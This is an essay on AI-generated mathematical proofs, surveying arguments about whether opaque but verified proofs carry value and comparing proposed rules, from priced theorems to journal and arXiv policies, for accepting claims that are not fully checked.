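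Even a rough graph helps in deciding which papers in the October release to check. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release cite the theorem that no zeros of the zeta function have real part above 7/8. That theorem has a Lean proof, so checking it again would remove little risk. The 2-converse and Fontaine–Mazur papers were still unverified in November. The theorem on Hilbert's tenth problem no longer depends on either of them, but Sun's result on 38 unknowns still depends on the 2-converse, which is a reason to check the 2-converse paper first.

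## Is a claim worth accepting if nobody understands why it is true?

Careful checking can establish that a theorem is true, but many mathematicians also expect a proof to show why. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a set of professional guidelines, describes proofs as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. Most proofs used to provide both, so mathematicians seldom had to decide how much either was worth without the other.

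### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a proof alone does little to make mathematicians confident of a theorem. They were criticizing program verification, the attempt to prove by formal logic that software meets its specification. Its supporters wanted programming to be more like mathematics, but the three computer scientists replied that mathematicians hardly ever use formal logic to decide what to believe.

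They described a proof as a message. A mathematician first explains it to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it believable, she circulates a draft and then submits it to a journal. Readers restate the argument in their own terms, find other proofs, generalize the theorem and use it in their own work, and each success adds some confidence. Few theorems get this far. Stanisław Ulam estimated that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which their colleagues ignored.

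De Millo and colleagues thought that formal verifications could never go through this social process, because nobody would read anything so long and tedious. They also predicted that a verifier given a real program would never return "VERIFIED". This was wrong, since programmers have verified a complete C compiler and Lean accepts proofs with millions of lines. Fukui concludes that they were right about acceptance being social but wrong about where the social process would end up.

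Much of the process described in the 1979 argument provides evidence that a theorem is true. A program that checks every step can also provide this kind of reliability, so the argument is weaker now that such programs work.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

The topologist William Thurston made a different argument in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), and better proof checkers do not affect it. He held that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of how they do it. In his view, the dispute over the 1976 computer proof of the four colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true, and had little to do with doubts that the proof was correct. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not want the list.

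Thurston illustrated understanding by listing several ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving point and the best straight-line approximation to a curve. A formal definition makes these look like one idea, but someone who knows only the definition will miss many of the derivative's uses.

Thurston had also seen new results drive mathematicians away from a field. As a young man, he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". Interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from, and other mathematicians wanted to prove theorems and understand the subject themselves.

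Thurston said explicitly that he was not proposing weaker standards of proof. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article on speculative mathematics had prompted his essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels. They warned that a mathematician as powerful as Thurston should be careful about inferring other people's needs from his own experience. *As Thurston Says* contrasts his essay, which philosophers and teachers cite constantly, with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers in their work.

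### DeMillo and Lipton on the October release

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 article, returned to its argument after OpenAI's October release. They make three objections, under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

The objection about specification is that good definitions come from long human argument. In 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0, and a cube with a cubic cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians took about another century to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton fear that a machine will settle on its definitions too early and prove a trivial or irrelevant version of the problem. This worry is serious for new concepts but much less so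 for the Riemann hypothesis, whose definitions were settled long ago.

The regress concerns trust in software. Anyone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system. DeMillo and Lipton mistakenly add the AI model's chain of reasoning to this list. The kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how the model found it. The other risks are real, as the kernel bugs of summer 2026 showed, but independent checkers reduce them.

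In their third objection, DeMillo and Lipton suppose that the definitions and the software are perfect, and ask "So what?" A reader who learns that Lean has accepted an unreadable proof gains a single bit of information. Other people benefit from a proof by using its techniques elsewhere, so if a graduate student cannot get a new idea from a manuscript, its utility is "effectively zero". DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to pick one theorem and send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and answer questions.

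Some of the October manuscripts contain techniques that people can use. *What the Machine Invented* had an AI system read selected proofs from the release, trace up to three promising techniques through each one, and search the literature for earlier versions. Most of those techniques have not yet been tested elsewhere. But Bhargava and Burungale used a comparison between elliptic curves from OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem to prove a stronger theorem.

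### De Toffoli and Duede on the Riemann proof

The complaint better fits Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at least as he first released it, in Lean code without a paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long, then said this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. The organizations behind Lean and its library announced their "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

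De Toffoli and Duede call the result an empty triumph. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since in principle each mathematician can check it alone. To provide such a reason, proofs have had to be written so that experts could understand their ideas and discuss them. Many people regard formal proof as the ideal, but De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI formalizations may lead mathematicians to want a different one.

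Lean code is shareable in the sense that anyone with a large enough computer can check it without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic. But that person relies on the checker and does not see for herself why the steps work. Duede and Davey had argued in 2024 that a proof checker can give its users a priori knowledge of a theorem even when the proof is too long to read. The two articles are easiest to reconcile if the Riemann code gave people knowledge but not the personal grasp that mathematicians expect from a proof.

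Alpöge had part of the strategy in mind from the beginning, though he had not explained it to anyone else, so it is also an exaggeration to say that nobody had any idea why the argument worked. In his announcement, quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he says he had been trying to combine "two quite different ideas" that appeared together in a toy problem, and that he steered the work towards a similar situation for the Riemann hypothesis. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him.

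### Correct proofs without value, and valuable mistakes

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They use "epistemic value" to mean a proof's ability to do what mathematicians need proofs to do.

Correctness is not enough, because a proof may establish something nobody cares about. A program could derive true statements from the axioms forever without producing anything relevant to mathematicians' work. Even a proof of an interesting theorem may fail to show how the result follows from things people already understand. Weatherall and Wolfson cite a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav about an oracle that can determine whether any given mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

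They argue that correctness is not necessary by pointing to mistakes that created whole fields. Henri Poincaré claimed that a test based on homology, which roughly counts the holes in a space, could recognize a three-dimensional sphere. He then found a space, built from a dodecahedron, that passes the test but is not a sphere. The corrected question became the Poincaré conjecture, and work connected with it led to three Fields Medals and a fourth that Grigori Perelman declined. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's foundations for arithmetic, which started decades of research in logic.

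Correctness still matters despite these examples. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that a wrong proof cannot justify a theorem on its own and that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments. The mistakes were valuable only because somebody found them and worked out what had gone wrong. The sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn Hodge manuscripts was useful in a small way, because it led Lekili and Sheridan to explain what the method could not do.

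They also say that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalizing the controversial argument. That has been largely true so far, but there are exceptions. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked other mathematicians to formalize a theorem of his that he was unsure of, and according to Fukui, they finished in July 2022.

Weatherall and Wolfson call AI-generated text "essentially sterile" because, they argue, any contribution to mathematics comes from the people who engage with it. But the same is true of a human paper that nobody reads. In a footnote, they accept that a sound AI proof has value if it stimulates mathematicians as other people's work does. Their objection then depends on whether people can learn from these proofs, which will vary from proof to proof.

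### What people can do with a bare answer

Someone who applies a theorem often needs only its truth. Miller's primality test with bases up to 2(ln n)² gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and a programmer can rely on it without knowing why. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues gave the example of the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which programmers used for years because it worked much better in practice than the original version, although nobody had yet proved that it was better.

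DeMillo and Lipton reply that a theorem conditional on a conjecture remains valid whether the conjecture is true or false. That is correct, but a conditional theorem about Miller's test does not establish whether a particular number is prime. A proof of the hypothesis would establish that the test's results are correct. Weatherall and Wolfson similarly concede that merely knowing whether some theorems are true can help in proving others.

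Knowing whether a claim is true, even without knowing why, also changes what researchers work on. Before November 2026, people working on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture did not know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, so some of them were bound to be wasting their time. OpenAI's disproof ended the search for a proof, even for people who never read it.

But an answer can also discourage people from looking for an explanation. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, after he had left academic mathematics. He hoped a younger mathematician would write up the proof, but his claim to the result had removed the incentive. He says the hard part of another of his results was finding the right definitions, after which the proof was easy. Mathematicians give most of the credit for theorems, so if machines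 supply the theorems, people may have less reason to work on definitions and explanations.

*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a computer producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important. They might have taken longer to do so, since the theorem drew Wiles to the problem.

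A proof that nobody understood would be worth more for the Riemann hypothesis than for Fermat's Last Theorem. Few results depend on Fermat's theorem, and mathematics benefited mainly from the methods people invented to prove it. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalizations, so a proof would be useful as soon as it was checked. De Toffoli and Duede therefore chose a difficult example for their argument, because few theorems are worth as much without an explanation.

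### How soon an explanation follows

A proof that few people understand at first can become widely understood later. According to De Millo and colleagues, hardly anyone understood forcing when Paul Cohen introduced the technique in set theory in the 1960s. Other mathematicians connected it with familiar ideas, and by 1979 graduate students studied it routinely.

People have simplified some AI proofs more quickly. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers published simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of OpenAI's. Within five days of Alpöge's announcement, Sernau and colleagues had cut the Riemann proof to less than a two-hundredth of its length, and Liu then turned it into a conventional written proof. A shorter proof may not explain why the claim is true, but people can search it for an explanation much more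 easily.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems tended to build arguments from basic facts where human mathematicians would cite an established theorem. A reader who knows this can look for the theorem that a long calculation replaces.

Fifty years after the computer proof of the four colour theorem, mathematicians are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours are enough. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that nobody can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours so that every solution of a² + b² = c² uses both. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes and that nobody has read it. A better proof may not exist. Ian Stewart, quoted in *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014), thought it naive to imagine that every provable theorem has an intellectually satisfying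 proof.

Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao, in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, expect mathematicians to adapt, as they did to earlier computer proofs. After the disputes over the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, authors began publishing code that others could run, confining the computations to clearly stated lemmas, and adding numerical checks. But Klowden and Tao warn of "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give little insight. Training a system only for correctness does not reward it for including the motivation and heuristics that human authors usually supply.

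McBurnett quotes a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Tao proposed giving less credit for solving a problem first and more for "proof digestion". This includes exposition, refereeing and giving a result its "right proof rather than its first proof".

### No knowledge, or knowledge of little worth

Critics of opaque proofs often conflate the claim that such a proof gives no knowledge that the theorem is true with the claim that the knowledge it gives has little value.

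Thurston made only the second claim, since he took it for granted that people knew the four colour theorem was true. Paul Erdős also made only the second claim. He would have been "much happier" with a proof that needed no computer, but he accepted the existing one because "beggars cannot be choosers". DeMillo and Lipton make both claims. They say that an unreadable machine artifact "fails to function as a proof at all", but when they object about utility, they grant that the theorem is true and ask what use that is. De Toffoli and Duede come closer to the first claim when they tie intelligibility to justification.

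Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, distinguish mathematical knowledge, a body of results with supporting arguments and evidence, from understanding, which requires a grasp of how the ideas depend on one another. When the Lean and Mathlib organizations certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians could publicly state their grounds for accepting the theorem. By this definition they had knowledge, even if their understanding was incomplete.

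The first claim is hard to defend when several independent programs have checked a proof. It would mean that nobody knows the result about colouring numbers up to 7,825, although the evidence for it is better than the evidence for many published theorems. The second claim is often right, but the value of an unexplained theorem depends on what people want to do with it.

Understanding a proof matters more for knowing that the theorem is true when no program has checked the proof. Klowden and Tao point out that one misplaced sign can ruin a long calculation, but that experts can probably repair local errors if the proof has a clear strategy and resembles earlier successes. Understanding the strategy therefore gives a reader evidence that the theorem is true, while a reader of an opaque, unchecked proof must rely on the author's track record.

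### What the two claims imply for probabilistic evidence

If people cannot know a theorem without understanding why it is true, then they cannot know that a number is prime from any number of Miller–Rabin rounds. They could not know it from trial division either, which mathematicians accept as a proof although it explains no more. A user of Miller–Rabin can still understand why the test works, since the proof of its error bound is much easier to understand than the Riemann code.

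If unexplained knowledge is worth less, but still worth something, then probabilistic evidence is useful when people only need the answer. A programmer choosing an encryption key does not care why her number is prime. But learning in 1990 that Fermat's Last Theorem was 99.9 percent likely to be true would have given mathematicians very little of what they later gained from Wiles's proof.

Heuristic arguments can offer some explanation, as the Hardy–Littlewood formula does for Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has proved that conjecture, but mathematicians arguably understand it better than they would understand the Riemann hypothesis on the day a proof appeared.

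Mathematicians can hope to understand an opaque proof later, but this hope hardly applies to probabilistic proofs. Sernau and colleagues could shorten Alpöge's code because it contained a complete argument. A list of the bases for which a number has passed a primality test contains no argument to shorten, and neither does a company's record of correct theorems. At most, such evidence can persuade somebody that a proof is worth looking for. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues reported that supporters of probabilistic proofs hoped working with them might eventually lead to a more convincing classical proof. If a company announces a theorem and keeps the proof secret, mathematicians who want to know why it is true have to start from the beginning.

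## What rules have been proposed for accepting claims that are not fully proved?

The proposals differ mainly in what they let a reader do with an unproved claim. The most permissive would let her use it as a premise in a new proof. Some would let her cite it only as motivation, and others would not count it as proved until a program has checked it.

### Theorems with a price tag

Zeilberger (1993), in *Theorems for a Price*, imagined an abstract from around 2100 that reports that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999 and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion. Other mathematicians could use such a result as a premise if they stated its price. A theorem deduced from two statements that would cost p and q to prove completely would have a price of p + q.

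The idea grew out of identities that computers can prove by a routine method Zeilberger had developed with Herbert Wilf. One such identity is that, for every n, the fractions C(n, k)/2ⁿ, taken over every k, add up to 1, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For n = 2 the fractions are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4, and for n = 3 they are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. To prove the identity, a program looks for a function G such that, when n increases by 1, the fraction for each k changes by exactly G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k). When these changes are summed, each value of G is added once and subtracted once, so the total stays the same. Here G(n, k) = −C(n, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ works, as a few lines of algebra confirm.

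For a complicated identity, finding G means solving a huge system of linear equations whose coefficients contain n and other variables. The system is much easier to solve with specific numbers in place of the variables. Zeilberger argued that a system with more equations than unknowns is unlikely to have a solution by chance. If the system has a solution for several choices of numbers, the identity is almost certainly true, and he thought a complete proof would usually be a waste of money.

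Choosing the numbers at random can give this evidence a proved error bound. If no suitable G exists, the system is solvable only when the chosen numbers make a certain polynomial zero. If each number is chosen from S values, a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere is zero for at most a fraction d/S of the choices. For d = 1,000 and S = one billion, a false identity would pass one trial with probability at most one in a million.

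No such calculation exists for Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has a procedure that is certain to settle it at any price, and its probability would be a matter of judgement. According to *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017), published probabilities may be useful only if they are objective, and errors in them can grow as people build on them. Adding prices has the smaller flaw that p + q counts the cost of an unproved lemma twice if A and B both depend on it.

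A journal reprinted the essay in 1994 with a rejoinder by George Andrews, a leading expert on such identities. In Zeilberger and Andrews's *Theorems for a price*, Andrews praises the method but finds "not one scintilla of evidence" that mathematics is about to become less rigorous. To provide such evidence, Zeilberger would need identities that his computer had discovered, that mattered outside the study of identities, and that were too complicated for his algorithm to prove.

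Andrews also gave an example of a computer discovery that people had to explain. The first 500,000 terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … add up to 3.1415906535897932…. The sixth decimal digit is 0 instead of 2, but the next ten match those of π. Three mathematicians proved why this happens in 1989. Zeilberger (1996), in *Opinion 10*, answered with a one-line computer proof by Gert Almkvist.

One later result, a conjecture by Andrews and David Robbins about counting symmetrical stacks of cubes, met Andrews's third condition for about a year. *A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* (2008) reduced the conjecture to a finite calculation that would have required a huge technical effort at the time. The paper argued that the calculation would give no new insight and would probably be easy in twenty years.

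The proof took one year to complete. In *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be* (2017), Zeilberger recalls that Andrews gladly accepted the completed version for a leading journal, although the earlier version already contained all the main ideas. Zeilberger and Drew Sills also had a disproof of a conjecture by Hans Rademacher, which they considered conclusive but not rigorous, but two journals rejected it.

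### Labels for speculative work

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn proposed letting journals publish unproved claims under a clear label. A speculative paper would use "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Its title or abstract would include a word such as "speculative", so that the warning would appear wherever somebody cited the paper. Readers could cite it as inspiration or in other speculative work, but would have to take care before using it in a rigorous proof.

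They also wanted to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever supplied the proof. Without that rule, an unproved announcement can discourage other people from working on the problem. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory while Jaffe was working on the same problem with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. The three resumed work only two years later, when no proof had appeared, and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

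In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Michael Atiyah agreed that mathematicians should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but he found the tone of the proposal authoritarian and thought its view of mathematics would condemn the subject to "an arthritic old age". He argued that new fields needed the freedom that had let Leonhard Euler and Srinivasa Ramanujan reach important results without rigour. He also objected to the rule on credit. W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theorem on harmonic forms was faulty, and others corrected it, but mathematicians still honoured Hodge for the idea.

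Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that labeling speculation as speculation would not suppress it. This seems right about labels, but it does not settle who deserves the credit.

In the same set of responses, the historian Jeremy Gray objected on more practical grounds that an author who mistakenly believes a proof is complete will not label it speculative, and that a referee may make the same mistake. OpenAI's withdrawn Hodge manuscripts would have passed under Jaffe and Quinn's rule, because they were presented as proofs. A label based on what somebody has checked would be more useful for such papers than one based on what the author believes.

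### Conditional theorems and cryptographic keys

Two existing practices let people use unproved claims. A conditional theorem includes the unproved assumption in its statement. A priced theorem also gives the probability that the assumption is true and the cost of proving it, which conditional theorems rarely include.

Cryptographers use "probable primes" without proving them prime, since they don't need to cite their primality as a theorem. How much error they tolerate depends on the application. OpenSSL limits the chance of error to 2⁻¹²⁸, which is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try. A much lower limit would add little security, because an attacker would do better to guess the key.

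### Rules written for AI-generated proofs

The strictest recent proposal came from the mathematician Emily Riehl, who would not count AI-generated text as a proof until somebody had formalized it. Defending the idea in the forum thread *Discussion* (Lean Zulip, 2025), Riehl accepted that this is a higher standard than mathematicians apply to each other. Riehl justified it by saying that human authors' theorems are often still true when their proofs contain mistakes.

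Timothy Chow replied that many proofs are partly human and partly computed. He had served on the committee that gave a prize to the finished proof about stacks of cubes. That proof relied on a commercial program, and he had to email one of its authors for a missing component. Chow also pointed out that a rule that adds months of work for honest authors would reward people for hiding their use of AI.

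Terence Tao suggested formalizing only the most intricate part of a paper and taking the lemmas that part needs as axioms. But Jason Rute warned on the Lean community forum that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". Tao's approach is therefore safest when the axioms are well-established theorems.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026. The group had received over 600 replies to a survey about OpenAI's announcement of many results without details. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other people cannot use. If they continue, the procedure depends on whether a mathematician fully understands the result. A mathematician who does should post a preprint, submit it to a journal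 and give talks.

If nobody understands the result, the company should search the literature for related ideas, write the proof in a conventional style, and deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls. It should publish the prompts, the computing cost, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It should formalize the proof "as far as possible" and report the formalization status if full formalization would take too long. It should also help pay for the work of understanding the proof. These rules give readers most of what they need to judge a result, but they set no minimum level of checking before others build on it.

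OpenAI followed some of this advice in its October release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company warned of possible problems in results without a Lean version and promised to correct them quickly. Every earlier version stays public, so someone who has cited a paper can see what changed. OpenAI put the files in its own GitHub repository, which does not meet the request for independent hosting. It said it was exploring alternatives.

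The company's August repository had more precise labels. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file lists twelve main results with the exact Lean theorem and axioms for each, so a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. It gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that the reviewers were AI systems.

*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) is a website for AI-generated proofs that may not have been checked at all. Its founder, Trombetti, wants mathematicians to find gaps, suggest repairs, identify results that are already known, and eventually certify proofs that seem correct. He has posted claimed solutions to problems in group theory without checking every detail himself. Posting proofs there helps to find reviewers and avoid repeated attempts at the same problem, but a reader would still need to know how many people had worked through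 a proof.

arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, requires authors to report significant use of AI and take full responsibility for the contents. It does not require formal proofs. As CERN Courier (2026) reported in July, authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. Invented references or leftover remarks from the model count as evidence. In an explanation quoted by 404 Media, such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". The rule catches careless authors, but a subtle mathematical error leaves no such trace.

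On 1 October, Boboris (2026) announced a further limit of two new papers per author per month in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The server had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. Under the new limit, one author would need about 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release.

Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* also allow only humans to be authors and hold them responsible for the correctness of the paper and its citations. Authors must declare any use of AI and identify any idea or proof that came from an AI system. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has similar rules for authors and forbids referees to upload a manuscript to an AI tool, so authors can use AI graders before submission but referees cannot use them afterwards.

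The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* leaves responsibility for correctness "exclusively with the human authors". It suggests that professional societies might insist on formal verification "when appropriate".

| Rule | Formal proof | Responsible human author | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeilberger's priced theorems | no | no | price |
| Jaffe and Quinn's labels | no | no special rule | speculative status |
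| Riehl's proposal | required | no special rule | readable text as well |
| Advisory Group, result that somebody understands | no | required | usual academic practice |
| Advisory Group, result that nobody understands | as far as possible | no, but the company must support later work | prompts, cost, failures and status |
| OpenAI's October release | for some results | no named person | status, revisions and number of attempts |
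| ProofForum | no | no | open review |
| arXiv | no | required | significant AI use |
| The two journal policies | no | required | AI use, including in proofs |

### When a check is worth its cost

These rules mostly assign responsibility, and leave open how much checking a particular claim deserves. A simple decision rule is to check a claim when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss if nobody notices, and c is the cost of the check. L has to include the losses to later results that use the claim.

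Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs 40 hours to check a proof, for a total of $4,000. An AI system can instead formalize the proof for $300, and the specialist then needs two hours to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, for a total of $500. An error costs $1,000 in wasted reading and corrections, plus $5,000 for each later paper that uses the result. The $300 is what Adamczewski and Bloom allowed for finding and formalizing a solution to one Erdős problem, and the other figures are invented.

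| Claim | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Worth $4,000? | Worth $500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated curiosity | 10% | $1,000 | $100 | no | no |
| Lemma used in 5 papers | 2% | $26,000 | $520 | no | just |
| Lemma used in 50 papers | 2% | $251,000 | $5,020 | yes | yes |

If the calculation ignored later papers, the expected loss from the lemma used in 50 papers would be only $20, and neither check would be worth its cost.

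Anyone generating a cryptographic key must choose how many rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test to run. Suppose accepting a composite as prime would cost a billion dollars and computing costs a dollar an hour, so a half-millisecond round costs about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. For a random 1,024-bit candidate, the worst-case bound on the test's error justifies 31 rounds. The average-case bound justifies only two, because the expected loss after two rounds is less than a trillionth of a dollar.

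By contrast, a one-in-a-billion risk of a software bug carries an expected loss of a dollar. A second, independently written program could run forty rounds for less than a thousandth of a cent. The rule therefore favours running a second program over adding rounds to the first, and it does not require a deductive proof that the number is prime.

### How cheaper formalization changes the answer

A check is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss from an error. For the lemma used in five papers, that threshold is about 15 percent for a $4,000 check by a specialist and about 2 percent for a $500 formalization. At these prices, checking the roughly 216 problems in OpenAI's October release that lack complete Lean certificates would cost $864,000 with specialists or $108,000 with formalization.

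The actual price of a proof varies greatly. *July October 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* describes Cobblestone, an AI tool that proves theorems about software in the proof assistant Coq. Each run cost $1.25 and took about 15 minutes on average, but many runs failed. Even with outside help, Cobblestone proved at most 58 percent of the theorems, which came from projects whose definitions were already formal.

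$300 could be far too little for a research paper that depends on theory nobody has formalized. But the cost of formalizing such papers is falling too. Fukui notes that Kevin Buzzard began a funded five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, and that Claude finished a formal proof in eleven days in 2026. Zeilberger thought mathematicians would accept less than certainty mainly because he expected certainty to become more and more expensive, but for many theorems it is now becoming cheaper.

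Lower prices also weaken Chow's objection to Riehl's rule, because authors have less reason to hide their use of AI if formalization takes days instead of months. But checking will still cost something as long as a person has to read the statement. In the example, reading it costs $200, so the isolated curiosity would not be worth checking even if the computing were free.

The decision rule needs a value for p, which nobody knows for most AI-generated proofs. It assumes that a check finds every error, although specialists miss mistakes and a formal statement can be wrong. It also leaves out the value of understanding, which Thurston considered the main product of mathematics.

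It also leaves out that a company publishing an unchecked proof avoids the work of checking it, while other people bear most of the loss if the proof is wrong. This is a good argument for making the company formalize its results, as the Advisory Group recommends, even when the company would gain little.

Finally, L can change, because a result that seemed isolated may turn out to be a lemma that fifty later papers need. Someone should check the proof before the first of those papers uses it. Whoever writes that paper will know to do so only if the original paper still includes a clear statement that nobody has checked the proof.
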